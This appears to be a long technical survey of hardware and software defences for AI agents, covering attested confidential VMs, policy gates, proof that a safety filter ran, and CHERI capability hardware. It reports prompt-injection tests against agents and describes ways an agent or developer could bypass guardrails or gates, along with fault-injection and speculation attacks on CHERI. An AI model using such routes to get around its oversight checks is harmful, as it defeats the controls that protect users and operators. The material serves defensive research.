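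*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into separate confidential virtual machines for the model, the agent's code and other companies' applications. Each machine starts from a public image, and its owner checks the attestation report before sending in the private weights, prompts or code. The other companies can check only the public image, not the private contents the owner added.

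Attestation is harder when agents delegate work. Suppose the office agent passes the invoice to a bookkeeping agent, which calls a payment tool. Each agent can verify the next component, but Forough and colleagues found no TEE with a built-in way to combine these checks for the user. Even a complete chain of valid reports would identify only the software at each step and wouldn't show that the final payment was the one the user had asked for.

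### Many agents in one confidential virtual machine

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, which runs many agents in one confidential virtual machine, where they share a model on a confidential GPU. The simplest design would give each agent its own confidential virtual machine, but an AMD server can run only about 500 of these at once, and an NVIDIA GPU can be split into at most seven partitions. Omega avoids both limits and starts another agent in about a tenth of a second, compared with 18 seconds for a separate confidential virtual machine.

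When agents share a virtual machine, the hardware boundary surrounds them all but doesn't separate them from one another. Omega's design therefore uses AMD's privilege levels to divide the virtual machine internally. A small monitor runs at the highest level, the software that manages the agents runs below it, and the agents and the model run at the lowest. An agent has no network or disk access of its own, so it has to ask the managing software for everything.

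Before sending any data, the user checks an attestation report from the processor. The report also includes a hash of the GPU's own report, so one signature links the processor, the GPU and the encrypted connection. A stolen attestation key would defeat this.

Omega then hashes each component as it loads it and stores the hashes. Hashing and attesting the model took 15.6 seconds, which is too slow to repeat for every request. For each request, Omega hashes only the request, the user's policy and the result, which takes about 0.2 seconds, and combines the new hashes with the stored ones. Bodea and colleagues used an automated prover to show that if the user accepts the final report, a genuine Omega system produced that result for that request. The proof assumes that the hardware's attestation works.

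The policy engine checks every message to a tool or another agent. A rule that lets an agent buy only one item could look like this, in simplified form:

```
allow :- functionIs("buy_item"), numCalls("buy_item") <= 1.
```

Rules can also restrict files, recipients and the values passed to a tool, or require the user's confirmation. The engine runs outside the agent, and the agent can't edit the rules. Omega records the agents' actions and the engine's decisions in a log where any later change can be detected, and sends the relevant entries to the user with the result.

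### What the Omega tests covered

Bodea and colleagues tested Omega on a server with two 96-core AMD processors and one H100. The agents used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to do tasks on copies of shopping, social media and other websites. Each step took 5–20% less time than when every agent had its own confidential virtual machine. Omega was 7% slower than unprotected virtual machines and 36% slower than unprotected containers, a lighter form of isolation. The paper's summary describes this as matching unprotected performance, which is fair for virtual machines but not for containers.

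Sharing should help more on a busy system. Bodea and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents on 64 servers, using records of real requests to Microsoft's cloud. With separate confidential virtual machines, one request in a hundred waited more than 38 seconds to start. Omega cut that delay about 20-fold.

For the attack tests, the researchers put malicious instructions directly into the context of GPT OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. They ran 20 user prompts for each type of attack and repeated the test ten times.

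| What the injected text tried to do | Success without a policy | Success with a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Send private data to an outsider | 99.5% | 0% |
| Repeat a purchase | 90% | 0% |
| Open a forbidden file | 100% | 0% |
| Use a privileged tool | 99.5% | 0% |
| Increase a money transfer | 100% | 0%, if the user refuses it |

The zeros show that the engine enforces its rules. But the researchers wrote a policy for each type of attack, so the zeros don't show how well a company would write rules before it knew the attacks. With the policy active, the agent made the correct tool call for only 81% of the prompts, compared with 71% under attack without a policy and 99% with no attack.

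None of these attacks tested the TEE, because the same policy engine on an ordinary computer would have blocked them too. The hardware matters if the cloud operator tampers with the engine, or if an agent breaks out of its sandbox and tries to reach it. But the prototype didn't yet use the privilege levels meant to separate agents from the engine, so the tests provide no evidence that this separation would hold. The researchers also ran the tests without measuring the software as it booted. They estimated that the privilege levels would add at most 0.03% to the running time.

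### Proof that a safety filter ran

A chatbot developer might advertise a safety filter but leave it switched off. Users can't inspect the server, and the developer may not want to publish the agent's prompts. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by measuring the filter and keeping the agent private.

The developer places an open-source filter inside a public wrapper program, which handles everything that enters or leaves the agent. The TEE loads the wrapper and computes its measurement, m. Only then does the wrapper load the private agent. When a user asks question x and receives answer r, the TEE signs a report containing m and

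d = H(x, r)

where H is a hash function. The user checks that the signature is genuine, that m matches the hash of the published wrapper, and that d matches the question and answer. If so, the published wrapper handled this exchange, and its code sends every answer through the filter. In tests, these checks detected every change to the filter's code, the report or the answer.

Jin and colleagues ran the system in an AWS Nitro Enclave with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Filtering and answering took 25–38% longer than on an ordinary server. In one test, the average response time rose from 2.1 to 2.8 seconds. Producing the report added about a tenth of a second, and checking it took five milliseconds. The rented machine cost 19 cents an hour instead of one cent, mainly because the enclave has to keep all its software in memory.

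The report covers less than a user might expect. The agent used GPT-5.1 and one of the filters used Llama Guard 3, both running on outside services. The TEE measured the code that called the filter model, but not the model itself. In a demonstration on Telegram, the report covered the answer but not the question, so a dishonest developer could presumably have presented a genuine answer to one question as the answer to another.

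Even a complete report would show only that the filter examined the answer and let it through. To conclude that the answer is safe, the user must also know that the filter lets through only safe answers, which no measurement can show. In the researchers' test, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe examples, and 13% of the examples it classed as safe were unsafe. The TEE would have signed a valid report for each unsafe example that the filter classed as safe.

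Because the filter is public, a malicious developer can try different wordings until a harmful answer passes. The private agent also runs inside the enclave, where it might exploit a bug in the wrapper to bypass the filter. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only prompts, not executable code, from developers, which would reduce this risk but rule out many agents. They warn against interpreting or advertising their system as proof of safety.

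Allen and colleagues describe how a language model inside a TEE could inspect a developer's private code for known vulnerabilities and hidden functions, then issue a score tied to the code's hash. Users could later match that hash with the one in an attestation report, without seeing the code. They would still depend on the model to find the flaws, and the score wouldn't apply to any code the agent wrote afterwards.

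### Changes after the measurement

As with the sales script, a launch measurement does not cover code that the agent writes later. Ordinary confidential virtual machines have a milder version of this problem. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) points out that these machines load drivers and programs as they run, and that customers can often see little or none of the code running inside.

The TEE could add a hash of each new script to its running record, which would give the company evidence of which script ran. But nobody can approve a new script's hash in advance, so something has to examine the script's contents. A proof checker can do this, and the TEE can measure the checker in advance because it doesn't change.

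Memory is harder to check because it has no fixed correct content. Omega encrypts and numbers the entries in the agent's stored memory, so the operator can't alter them or restore an old copy without detection. But if a hijacked agent saves a false note, such as "new account number confirmed by phone", Omega protects it like any other entry.

*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) proposes checking such claims against a separate record of what ran instead of relying on memory. Trusted software looks for the required step in that record before the agent acts. If the company requires a confirmation call and the record contains none, the note has no effect. The method works only for steps that the trusted software can record, so a call from an employee's desk phone would need other evidence.

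Many agents also send their requests to a model on another company's servers, where the agent's TEE can't measure it. The requests may pass through a router, a service that forwards them to several model providers and can read or alter everything on the way. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts the part of a router that handles the text into a TEE. That part has 851 lines of code and adds about six milliseconds to each request. The agent's computer verifies the router before sending anything, so the router's operator can't secretly rewrite a tool call. The design assumes that the provider and the model can be trusted.

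One partial remedy is to check more often. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) compares the model, the approved tools and a hash of the system prompt with their expected values just before each run. This would catch a tool replaced since the last run, but not a change during the run. The researchers tested it only in a simulation and did not measure the underlying software or the host machine.

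Another approach is to monitor what the agent does. In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe a system they designed for supercomputers, which compares an agent's file accesses, network connections and tool use with limits set for its task. They call this behavioural attestation, and it detected all four types of attack they implemented, usually in under a second. It isn't a gate in the sense used here, because the system collects evidence at intervals and responds after a violation. For example, it might suspend an agent that has started copying files, but it can't reverse a payment the agent has already made.

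### Measuring only the gate

If the company can't usefully measure the agent, it can run the gate separately and measure the gate instead. *aiAuthZ* (2026) keeps credentials on a gateway separate from the agent's computer. The agent writes a placeholder in place of the payment key, and the gateway inserts the real key only after authorising the call. As with the attested payment program, an agent that bypasses the gateway has no key.

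*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the Airlock of Ciliberto and colleagues, combines this idea with TEEs. It runs the agent in one confidential virtual machine and the gate in another. Omega puts both in the same virtual machine, and Abdollahi and colleagues object that an agent that took over the operating system could then take over the gate too.

In this design, the agent's machine has no usable disk or network connection of its own, so it reaches files and the network through two links to the gate. The firmware prevents it from sharing memory with anything else. The links stay in place even if the agent controls its entire operating system, which comes close to meeting Anderson's requirement that every access go through the check. The gate holds the real credentials and gives the agent fake ones.

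The gate also sends its log to a ledger on another system. The gate opens a new encrypted web connection only after the ledger has recorded it. If an attacker later takes over the gate, the earlier records survive.

Abdollahi and colleagues ran 12 tasks six times each, using GPT-6.1 Sol as the model. Tasks took 7% longer on average than when the agent and gate shared one machine (91.4 seconds, up from 85.7), and the ledger added another 4%. The agent spent most of this time waiting for the remote model, and its local work alone took 33% longer. These figures are approximate because the researchers imitated the necessary Arm technology on a development board, as no processor with it was on sale. They measured speed and checked that the system worked, but they didn't stage attacks and based their argument for its security on the design.

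The gate still requires trusting a lot of software. Its virtual machine includes a full Linux kernel, far larger than the operating system that Anderson considered too big to analyse. Abdollahi and colleagues note that attestation doesn't show whether measured software has been compromised since it started. They also exclude physical attacks and can't rule out every hidden signal between the agent and a dishonest host.

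The model, the invoice and the bank are unmeasured in this arrangement. The gate's network rules limit which services the agent may contact and what types of request it may send. If the rules allow payments through the bank, the gate will insert the real key even into a request to pay the fraudster's account, unless the company adds a rule about payees.

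## How capability hardware limits what a program can touch

On an ordinary processor, a pointer is only a number. If an attacker tricks a program into using the wrong number, the program reads or overwrites whatever its memory holds at that address. The operating system keeps programs apart, but it doesn't protect one part of a program from another. A bug in the code that reads invoices can therefore expose a payment key that another part of the same program uses.

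CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) is the main modern design for preventing this. It replaces the number with a capability that the processor checks at every access. CHERI began as a research project at the University of Cambridge and SRI International.

### The parts of a capability

On a 64-bit processor, a CHERI capability has 128 bits plus a validity bit. Half of the 128 bits hold an address, as in an ordinary pointer. The other half hold the bounds, the permissions (such as reading, writing or executing) and a type used for sealing. RISC-V International (2024), which maintains the open RISC-V processor standard, explains in its draft CHERI specification that the hardware keeps one validity bit for every 16 bytes of memory. The validity bit has no address of its own, and no instruction lets a program directly set it to one.

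An early version of CHERI used 256 bits for each capability. Current versions compress the bounds, because two full 64-bit bounds would not fit into the space left beside the address. The compression works somewhat like rounding a floating-point number to a fixed number of digits. Bounds are exact for a small buffer but may have to be slightly too wide for a very large one, so the software that allocates memory has to leave a gap after the large buffer.

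### Working with a 64-byte buffer

Suppose a program holds a read-only capability for a buffer at addresses 4,096 to 4,159. Its base is 4,096, and its top, which is one more than the last usable address, is 4,160. The processor lets the program read n bytes starting at address a if the capability is valid, unsealed and permits reading, and if

4,096 ≤ a and a + n ≤ 4,160

| What the program tries | What the processor does |
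|---|---|
| Read 8 bytes at 4,104 | Returns the data |
| Read 8 bytes at 4,156 | Raises an exception, because the last four bytes are outside |
| Write 8 bytes at 4,104 | Raises an exception, because the capability is read-only |
| Write the 128 bits of a capability into memory as ordinary data | Stores the bits but clears the validity bit |
| Extend the top from 4,160 to 8,192 | Refuses, or returns a capability that isn't valid |
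| Lower the top from 4,160 to 4,112 | Returns a valid capability for the first 16 bytes |

In the fourth row, the program tries to forge a capability. This fails even if the program gets all 128 bits right, because only an instruction that copies a valid capability can store one with its validity bit set. The program can use the forgery as data, but trying to access memory through it raises an exception.

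When the machine starts, the software receives a few root capabilities, which typically cover all of memory. Every other capability comes from an existing one. If an instruction derives a valid capability c′ from c, then

base(c) ≤ base(c′), top(c′) ≤ top(c) and permissions(c′) ⊆ permissions(c)

where ⊆ means "contains nothing beyond". No series of such steps can add a right that wasn't there at the start. A program that receives the 16-byte capability in the last row can't recover the other 48 bytes from it. It can get more rights only from someone who already has them, or by loading a capability from memory it is allowed to read.

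### A proof about every instruction

This argument fails if even one obscure instruction breaks the rule. Nienhuis and colleagues ruled that out for an early version, CHERI-MIPS, in *Rigorous Engineering for Hardware Security* (2020). They wrote a machine-checked proof about a model of the complete instruction set, detailed enough to boot an operating system. Let R(s) be all the capabilities that the running code could obtain from state s, for example by loading or narrowing those it has. With s ↠ s′ meaning, as before, that some number of instructions leads from s to s′, they proved that

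(s ↠ s′) ⇒ R(s′) ⊆ R(s)

for any program whatsoever, as long as no exception or switch to another compartment happens on the way. They also proved that a correctly set up compartment can't overwrite memory outside its limits before it gives up control.

The proof is about the instruction set, which describes what a processor should do, and a chip with a design error could behave differently. The proof also doesn't cover secrets that leak through timing or the software that hands out the first capabilities. If the operating system gives a program a capability for all of memory, the program can read all of it, and the theorem still holds.

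### Sealing and compartments

A program can keep a sealed capability and pass it on, but can't access memory through it. Changing its address or bounds makes it invalid. Only a specific operation, such as a jump to a fixed place in trusted code, can unseal it. This lets a program call code that has more rights than it does, without getting those rights itself.

In *Software Compartmentalization Trade-Offs with Hardware Capabilities*, Kressel, Lefeuvre and Olivier (2023) used sealing to build compartments on Morello, a prototype CHERI processor from Arm. The compartments share one range of addresses. Two capabilities in special registers, one for code and one for data, confine the running compartment's ordinary memory accesses. Only a small trusted program, the switcher, can read the table that holds the compartments' pairs of capabilities.

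To call a function in another compartment, the caller uses a sealed capability to jump into the switcher. The switcher saves the caller's pair where only a new sealed capability can reach it, installs the other compartment's pair and stack, and starts the function. The function returns through the new sealed capability. Neither compartment can choose its own limits, because neither can read or change the table.

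The caller can also share data with the function without copying it. If it passes a capability for one buffer as an argument, the function can use that buffer even though it lies outside the function's own region.

### Confining an invoice parser

Suppose the office agent's software uses someone else's parser to find the account number and amount in an invoice. The company has no proof about the parser and hasn't read its code. It puts the parser in a compartment with these capabilities, plus a sealed one for returning to the caller:

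| Memory | Addresses | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice | 4,096–8,191 | Read |
| The result | 12,288–12,351 | Write |
| The parser's code | 65,536–98,303 | Read and execute |
| The parser's working memory | 131,072–147,455 | Read and write |

The payment key is at address 200,000. If a malicious invoice exploits a bug and gives an attacker complete control of the parser, the attacker still can't read the key, because none of the parser's capabilities covers that address and the parser can't make one that does. The attacker also can't send the invoice to anyone if the company gave the parser no way to call the network code.

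But the attacker can write the fraudster's account number into the result, because the parser has to be able to write there. As with the sales script, the hardware only limits the damage, and it would also run a parser that always returns the wrong amount. The caller therefore has to treat the result as untrusted, check the account against the approved list, and set a timer in case the parser never returns.

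The caller must also avoid sharing more access than the parser needs. If the input buffer contained a capability for the payroll records, the parser could load and use it, unless the caller had withheld permission to load capabilities from the buffer.

### Pure-capability and hybrid programs

Compilers can use CHERI in two ways. In pure-capability mode, every pointer is a capability, normally with bounds for the object it points to. In hybrid mode, only the pointers that a programmer marks are capabilities, and the rest remain 64-bit numbers confined to the compartment's region. Either mode would prevent the parser from accessing the payment key. Pure-capability mode also makes the parser harder to take over, because the hardware stops many of the bugs that attackers exploit.

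Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?*, reproduced common memory bugs in small test programs and ran each one 200 times. Pure-capability code on Morello caught all the buffer overflows and out-of-bounds accesses, but it did not catch programs reading memory they had never written to, which can expose data left there by earlier code. By default, the compiler sets bounds around a whole record rather than each field, so an overflow from one field into the next can go undetected.

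### What larger pointers cost

Meignan--Masson and colleagues adapted several databases to Morello and compared them with ordinary versions on the same board. They also tested Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE), which is already on sale, on a commercial server. MTE gives each pointer and each 16-byte piece of memory a four-bit tag and checks that the two match. With only 16 possible tags, a wrong pointer sometimes matches by chance, and MTE caught 89% of the out-of-bounds accesses.

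| Database | Extra time with CHERI | Extra time with MTE | Lines added for CHERI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite | None measurable | None measurable | 35 of 404,000 |
| LadyBugDB | Negligible | 9–14% | 55 of 370,000 |
| Redis | 5% | 1% | 140 of 281,000 |
| LevelDB, in memory | 53% | 7% | 12 of 93,000 |
| LevelDB, on disk | 48% | 1% | 12 of 93,000 |

The paper's summary gives CHERI's overhead as 20–60%, but only LevelDB's overhead falls in that range among these four databases. A 53% increase in running time reduces the number of operations per second by about a third.

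The difference depends largely on how many pointers a program follows. LevelDB keeps recent writes in a skip list, a chain of items linked by pointers with shortcuts, and each pointer doubles in size. SQLite and LadyBugDB organise their data mostly with integers, which stay the same size. Memory use shows the same pattern, rising by up to 66% in LevelDB and Redis but hardly at all in SQLite and LadyBugDB.

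Larger pointers slow a program most when its data would otherwise fit in the processor's cache. The cache stores data in 64-byte lines, each of which holds eight ordinary pointers but only four capabilities, so a chain of pointers that used to fit may spill into slower memory. If the data is far too big for the cache, the processor already has to fetch a new line for almost every step along a randomly ordered chain. Each fetch takes equally long for either kind of pointer, since both fit in one line. In a test that only followed such a chain, the slowdown shrank as the chain grew.

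Tests of individual data structures showed larger slowdowns, because a full database also spends time on other work, such as interpreting queries. Reading and writing a B+ tree, which packs many entries into each block, took 13–33% longer. Inserting into a linked list took up to 150% longer. A queue that two threads shared without locks slowed the most, taking 858% longer, but the slowdown fell to 149% when more threads competed for it.

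### Prototype problems and lasting costs

Some of this would happen on any CHERI processor, since the pointers are always twice as large. Other slowdowns come from Morello itself. It can store two capabilities only half as fast as two ordinary pointers, and the shared queue slowed down because atomic operations, which keep threads from interfering with one another, are slow on capabilities. The Cambridge team reported in *Early Performance Results from the Prototype Morello Microarchitecture* (Watson and colleagues, 2023) that some function calls also make Morello wait. Like most fast processors, it predicts where a program will jump next, but it doesn't predict changes in the bounds on executable code.

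Software can cause much larger slowdowns than the hardware does. *CHERI Performance Enhancement for a Bytecode Interpreter* (Lowther, Jacob and Singer, 2023) describes moving MicroPython, a small version of Python, to Morello. At first, the test programs took five times as long on average, and two took at least 100 times as long.

The main cause was one line of code that set the size of a memory block to four integers. Objects full of capabilities then needed two blocks instead of one. MicroPython advances the starting point of its search for free memory only when it allocates a single block, so it kept searching the same full memory. Basing the block size on pointer width removed the extreme slowdowns.

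A similar change to the limit for storing function calls on the stack cut one benchmark's running time from 3.7 times normal to 2.8. It fell to 1.9 when the researchers removed by hand some of the unnecessary instructions the compiler was producing. The average across all the programs ended at 1.7 times normal. The researchers expected better compilers to reduce it further, so 1.7 is probably too high an estimate for a mature system, though these tests don't directly measure the lasting slowdown.

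### The cost of crossing a boundary

Each move between compartments delays the program. Kressel and colleagues measured just under 400 processor cycles for a typical switch on Morello, and 900–1,000 for the rare switches when the cache held nothing useful. At Morello's 2.5 GHz, 400 cycles is 0.16 microseconds.

| What they isolated | Extra time |
|---|---|
| Two text-conversion functions in libsodium, a cryptographic library | 0.14% |
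| One encryption function in libsodium | 12.2% |
| The file system used by SQLite | 119.9% |

Isolating the encryption function added a lot of overhead because the function kept calling a tiny helper outside its compartment. Isolating all five chosen functions added less overhead than isolating that one alone. SQLite called its file system so often that it switched compartments 2.49 times per 1,000 instructions. At 400 cycles each, those switches add about 1,000 cycles. If the processor normally completes roughly one instruction per cycle, the running time should double, which is close to the measured result.

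Even so, the divided SQLite ran 1.4 times as fast as an ordinary one on Debian Linux on the same board. Linux also crosses a protection boundary for each file operation, but the researchers' own operating system was much lighter, so the comparison reflects more than the effect of CHERI. The invoice parser would incur little overhead, because it needs one call and one return per invoice.

### Adapting existing software

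Most application code needs few changes to run on capability hardware. Lowther and colleagues cite a port of the KDE desktop that changed 0.026% of its lines. Code that manages memory is much harder to port, and some memory allocators required changing as much as 10% of their code.

The usual problem on CHERI is that a program stores a pointer in an integer and later converts it back, which strips the pointer's bounds and validity bit. Redis had a less obvious problem because it relied on its command-line arguments being adjacent in memory and used a pointer to the first one to overwrite them all. CHERI forbids this because the pointer covers only the first argument, so Meignan--Masson and colleagues changed Redis to overwrite only that one.

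A program also needs all its libraries in pure-capability form. The researchers couldn't port MySQL because it uses OpenSSL, which they didn't have in that form. DuckDB ran only simple queries even after many repairs. The small line counts in the table above come from the ports that succeeded.

Dividing a program into compartments takes additional work. In the study by Kressel and colleagues, isolating one function with capabilities took a programmer one or two hours at most, but the functions had only 11 to 141 lines. For SQLite's file system, which has 5,800 lines, they used a less laborious method in which two compartments share a single region for all the data they exchange, and the work took under two days. The protection is weaker because each compartment can reach everything in the shared region at any time, and the method doesn't work when three compartments need the same data.

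### A small version for small devices

CHERIoT is a version of CHERI for 32-bit microcontrollers, the simple processors inside appliances and industrial equipment. Its capabilities have 64 bits plus the validity bit. Its designers made choices that suit chips with tens of kilobytes of memory but, according to CHERIoT's *ISA roadmap* (2024), would be wrong for a large server processor. CHERIoT comes with an operating system built from compartments and stops programs from using memory they have already freed.

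The first CHERIoT chip, SCI Semiconductor's ICENI, runs at up to 250 MHz. CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026), by a co-founder of SCI Semiconductor, announced the chip's arrival from the factory in March 2026.

### What is on sale in 2026

Buying a CHERI chip is still difficult. CHERIoT (2025) expected SCI Semiconductor's ICENI chip to reach mass production early in 2026. By September, SCI had made its first devices and reported orders worth more than £2 million, according to *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M* (Today's Startup News, 2026). But in November, Hackett's trade notice *SCI Semiconductor* (2026) still described the company as developing the chips.

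Development boards are easier to get. *Upstream target support for CHERI-enabled architectures*, a proposal to add CHERI to the widely used LLVM compiler, lists boards from lowRISC that imitate a CHERIoT processor on reconfigurable hardware. Codasip, a processor designer, sells a similar kit and licenses CHERI designs to chip makers, according to its chief executive in CHERI Alliance's *Why Codasip went all‑in on CHERI*. Jon Peddie Research's *Onsemi picks up Codasip’s low-end RISC-V business for $14.5 million* (2026) reports that the company has sold its low-end processor business and now concentrates on CHERI.

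None of these products is the kind of server processor that would run an AI company's agents. Morello is fast enough to test agent software, but it has only four cores and is still a research prototype.

A common standard would let compilers and operating systems support chips from different makers. RISC-V International's *CHERI Ratification Plan* assigns a task group to define one. In October 2025, according to the organisation's *RISC-V Tech Journal*, its architecture committee was still discussing how to organise the CHERI extensions. ServeTheHome lists four RISC-V base designs as ratified and the CHERI one as still in development.

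The draft is marked "Stable", which means that only limited changes are expected, though larger ones are still possible. It includes CHERIoT as an extension, so the small chips and any later large ones should share much of their basic design.

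## Weaknesses of capability hardware and its use for agent software

The proof about CHERI's instruction set doesn't cover speculative execution, physical faults, or the software that hands out capabilities. Researchers have broken CHERI's protection through each of these.

### The software that hands out memory

Programs get much of their memory from an allocator, a library that gives out blocks on request and takes them back. The allocator holds a capability for the whole pool, so it has to narrow each capability before passing it on. *Picking a CHERI Allocator* (Bramley, Jacob and colleagues, 2023) describes a tiny allocator written for ordinary computers. It compiles and gives out memory on CHERI without changes, but it never narrows its capabilities, so a program that asks for one byte gets access to every block the allocator has given out or will give out.

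Researchers tried five simple attacks on seven memory allocators, using a Morello board. In each attack, one part of a program allocates memory and passes it to a part that an attacker controls. Only snmalloc resisted all five. The default allocator in CheriBSD, the most mature operating system for CHERI, was vulnerable to three. A successful attack breaks the guarantee that a component can use only the rights it was given.

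The amount of code changed to adapt an allocator was a poor guide to its safety. Programmers changed 6.65% of the lines in dlmalloc, and it was still vulnerable to two attacks. The newer of two snmalloc versions needed changes to only 0.99% of its lines. These results date from 2023, and developers may have fixed some of the allocators since.

### Reuse of freed memory

Suppose the office software frees the buffer that held an invoice, and the allocator gives the same addresses to the code that holds the payment key. If the invoice parser kept its old capability, it can now read the key. The capability is genuine and the address is within its bounds, so the processor allows the access.

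The remedy is revocation, which cancels old capabilities before the allocator reuses the memory. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (Schreyer, 2026) describes a revocation system called Cornucopia. It quarantines freed blocks and marks them in a table. It periodically sweeps through memory and clears the validity bit of every capability that points to a marked block. Only then can the allocator reuse the blocks. The parser could still read the old invoice until the next sweep, but it could never read the key.

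Larger CHERI systems, unlike CHERIoT, don't necessarily have such protection switched on. In *Biting the CHERI bullet*, Faily (2025) expects that adding revocation would break compatibility with some existing software.

### Leaks through speculation

Fast processors guess which way a branch will go, run ahead, and undo the results if the guess was wrong. By then the abandoned instructions may have left traces in the cache. Song, Bognar and colleagues report in *SCHERI* (2026) that earlier researchers used this behavior to break CHERI's memory protection on CHERI-Toooba, a research processor. Such an attack requires running code on the same processor but doesn't require physical access.

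The earlier researchers proposed requiring every speculative access to use a capability that the program holds or could load. This would prevent a hijacked parser from reaching the payment key, but it wouldn't stop the payment code, which is allowed to read the key, from leaving traces of it in the cache. Constant-time code normally prevents such traces, but under speculation the processor may briefly run its instructions in an order the programmer didn't intend.

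Another proposal, BLACKOUT, has the processor mark secret data and block operations whose timing would depend on it. Song and colleagues found several ways for secrets to lose their mark during speculation and confirmed two of them on BLACKOUT's prototype. In their own design, SCHERI, the processor treats data on the stack as secret unless it has recorded that the data is public. They proved that constant-time programs stay constant-time under speculation on SCHERI. The proof is about a mathematical model, so the guarantee holds only for a chip that matches the model.

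### Induced faults

An attacker with physical access can use a laser or a disturbance in the power supply to flip a stored bit or make a processor skip a step. CHERI's designers exclude physical attacks from their threat model. In a master's thesis carried out at Ericsson, Schreyer tested the effects of such faults on an emulated CHERI-RISC-V processor, choosing exactly which bit to flip or which check to skip.

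| What the fault affects | Fewest faults needed | Guarantee lost |
|---|---|---|
| A capability's validity bit | 1 | Programs can't forge capabilities |
| A capability's bounds | 1 | Programs can't write outside their buffers |
| The check during a write | 1 or more, depending on the memory layout | Programs can't write outside their buffers |
| The table of freed memory | 1 | Old capabilities can't reach reused memory |

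Eight of the nine attacks succeeded, including three that took control of the program. The ninth came from work on ordinary 32-bit processors and depended on forging many pointers. Even on a 32-bit version of CHERI, making those pointers valid would have taken at least eight separate faults.

Because Schreyer aimed every fault, the results don't show what share of random or badly aimed faults would defeat the protection. Real attackers would probably need many attempts. Software alone can induce some faults. Rowhammer, for example, flips bits by rapidly accessing nearby memory. But these methods are often less precise than a laser.

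Schreyer proposed several defences but didn't test them. Error-correcting memory could repair a flipped validity bit, and a cryptographic code stored with each capability could reveal changes to its bounds. A second, differently written check would force the attacker to skip both checks. Compartments, which Schreyer also didn't test, could limit the damage after a successful attack.

Researchers have published far fewer attacks on CHERI than on TEEs, but this is weak evidence that CHERI is safer. TEEs protect valuable data in large clouds, whereas Arm made only a limited number of Morello boards for research. Attackers have had little to gain from attacking CHERI, and few researchers have had a chip to test.

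### What fifteen teams found

The best evidence on adopting CHERI comes from Faily's study for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Fifteen teams from industry and academia spent up to 12 months moving software of their choice to Morello. Their projects included drone software, a smart camera, a web stack and a Python interpreter. Each team wrote a final report, and Faily sorted passages from the reports into themes until further reports added no new themes. Faily did the sorting alone, and commercial restrictions prevented direct quotation, so outsiders can't easily check the interpretation.

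The study identified six kinds of obstacle: missing dependencies, scarce knowledge, missing tools, slow performance, unstable hardware and software, and old code that needed repair. Compartments caused particular trouble. Teams couldn't find adequate guidance on using them, and one team's debugger couldn't show which source code had caused a crash inside a compartment.

Changing the code was often easy. One team adapted a library of 216,650 lines by adding or changing 49 lines. But another team couldn't install a Python package because it needed NumPy and SciPy, which nobody had ported to CheriBSD. That would be a serious obstacle for agents, which often write Python scripts that use such libraries.

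The teams also reported that CHERI's tools found memory bugs that other tools had missed, and one team thought it worth testing code on Morello even if the finished product would run on ordinary chips. However, most teams tested whether their software worked but did little to test its security. Faily also warns that stopping a program at every forbidden access could be dangerous if the program controls a vehicle.

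### The confused deputy

Native code (code the processor runs directly) that an agent writes or downloads can run in a CHERI compartment, just as the invoice parser can. But many of an agent's harmful actions would go through tools it is supposed to use.

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing its legitimate rights. The name comes from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy about a compiler that could write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The directory also held the billing records. A user who had no right to change the billing file asked the compiler to save its output under that file's name, and the compiler used its own rights to overwrite the records.

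Capabilities solve Hardy's case because the user has to give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name, and the user has no capability for the billing records. The fraudulent invoice is harder to stop. The fraudster supplies only an account number, the agent passes it to the payment tool, and the tool uses its own right to pay. Every memory access along the way is valid, so CHERI does not block any of them.

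A payment tool could reduce the danger by giving the agent a separate software capability for each approved supplier. The agent could then not send money to an account number from an email, because no capability goes with it. But it could still pay the wrong approved supplier, or pay the right one too much, so the company would still need a policy engine.

The more rights an agent has, the more an attacker can do by confusing it. According to *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), coding agents were running with the developer's full privileges by 2026.

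### Capabilities for files, tools and services

Nobody appears to have published an agent system that runs on CHERI hardware. The nearest equivalent uses seL4, a verified operating system kernel that enforces capabilities in software. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) describes a team of five agents that handle a company's invoices, run on an emulated Arm processor. Each agent and tool has its own isolated memory and can contact only the others for which it holds a capability.

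The agent that reads email can't make payments, and every payment needs one agent to approve it and another to send it. The kernel identifies the calling agent to each tool, so a hijacked agent can't pose as another. The permissions are fixed before the system starts, so the company can check what the agents could do together as well as separately.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, these limits cut successful prompt injections from 48% to 7%, with no significant loss in completed tasks. When the attacker also controlled the agent's code, the kernel still blocked 73% of attacks. But as Alhindi points out, the approval agent can approve a false invoice. The kernel also doesn't examine the messages between agents, so a malicious instruction can pass from one to the next.

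*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon that enforces capabilities inside the harness. Every operation on a file, network or other resource requires a token, and the harness creates tokens only for the access a person has granted. An agent can start other agents but can't give them wider access than it was granted.

Agents can also write new tools in Lean. A tool's type lists the kinds of access it needs, so Lean's type checker rejects a tool that tries to use any other kind. The harness then runs the tool with only the tokens the agent already has. This resembles the type checking in proof-carrying code, but checks access rights instead of memory safety.

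Eisenach and colleagues proved properties of individual checks, for example that a file path can't lead outside the agent's folders. They didn't prove that the whole system is safe, and they rely on the build process rather than a proof to prevent forged tokens. They assume that an attacker has fully hijacked the model, which can then do anything its grant allows.

They measured what the limits cost on 37 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, giving Claude Opus 5 three attempts at each.

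| Setup | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|
| L3M with only limited or reversible tools | 27.0% |
| L3M with a command shell and no review | 41.7% |
| Claude Code with permission checks off | 59.5% |

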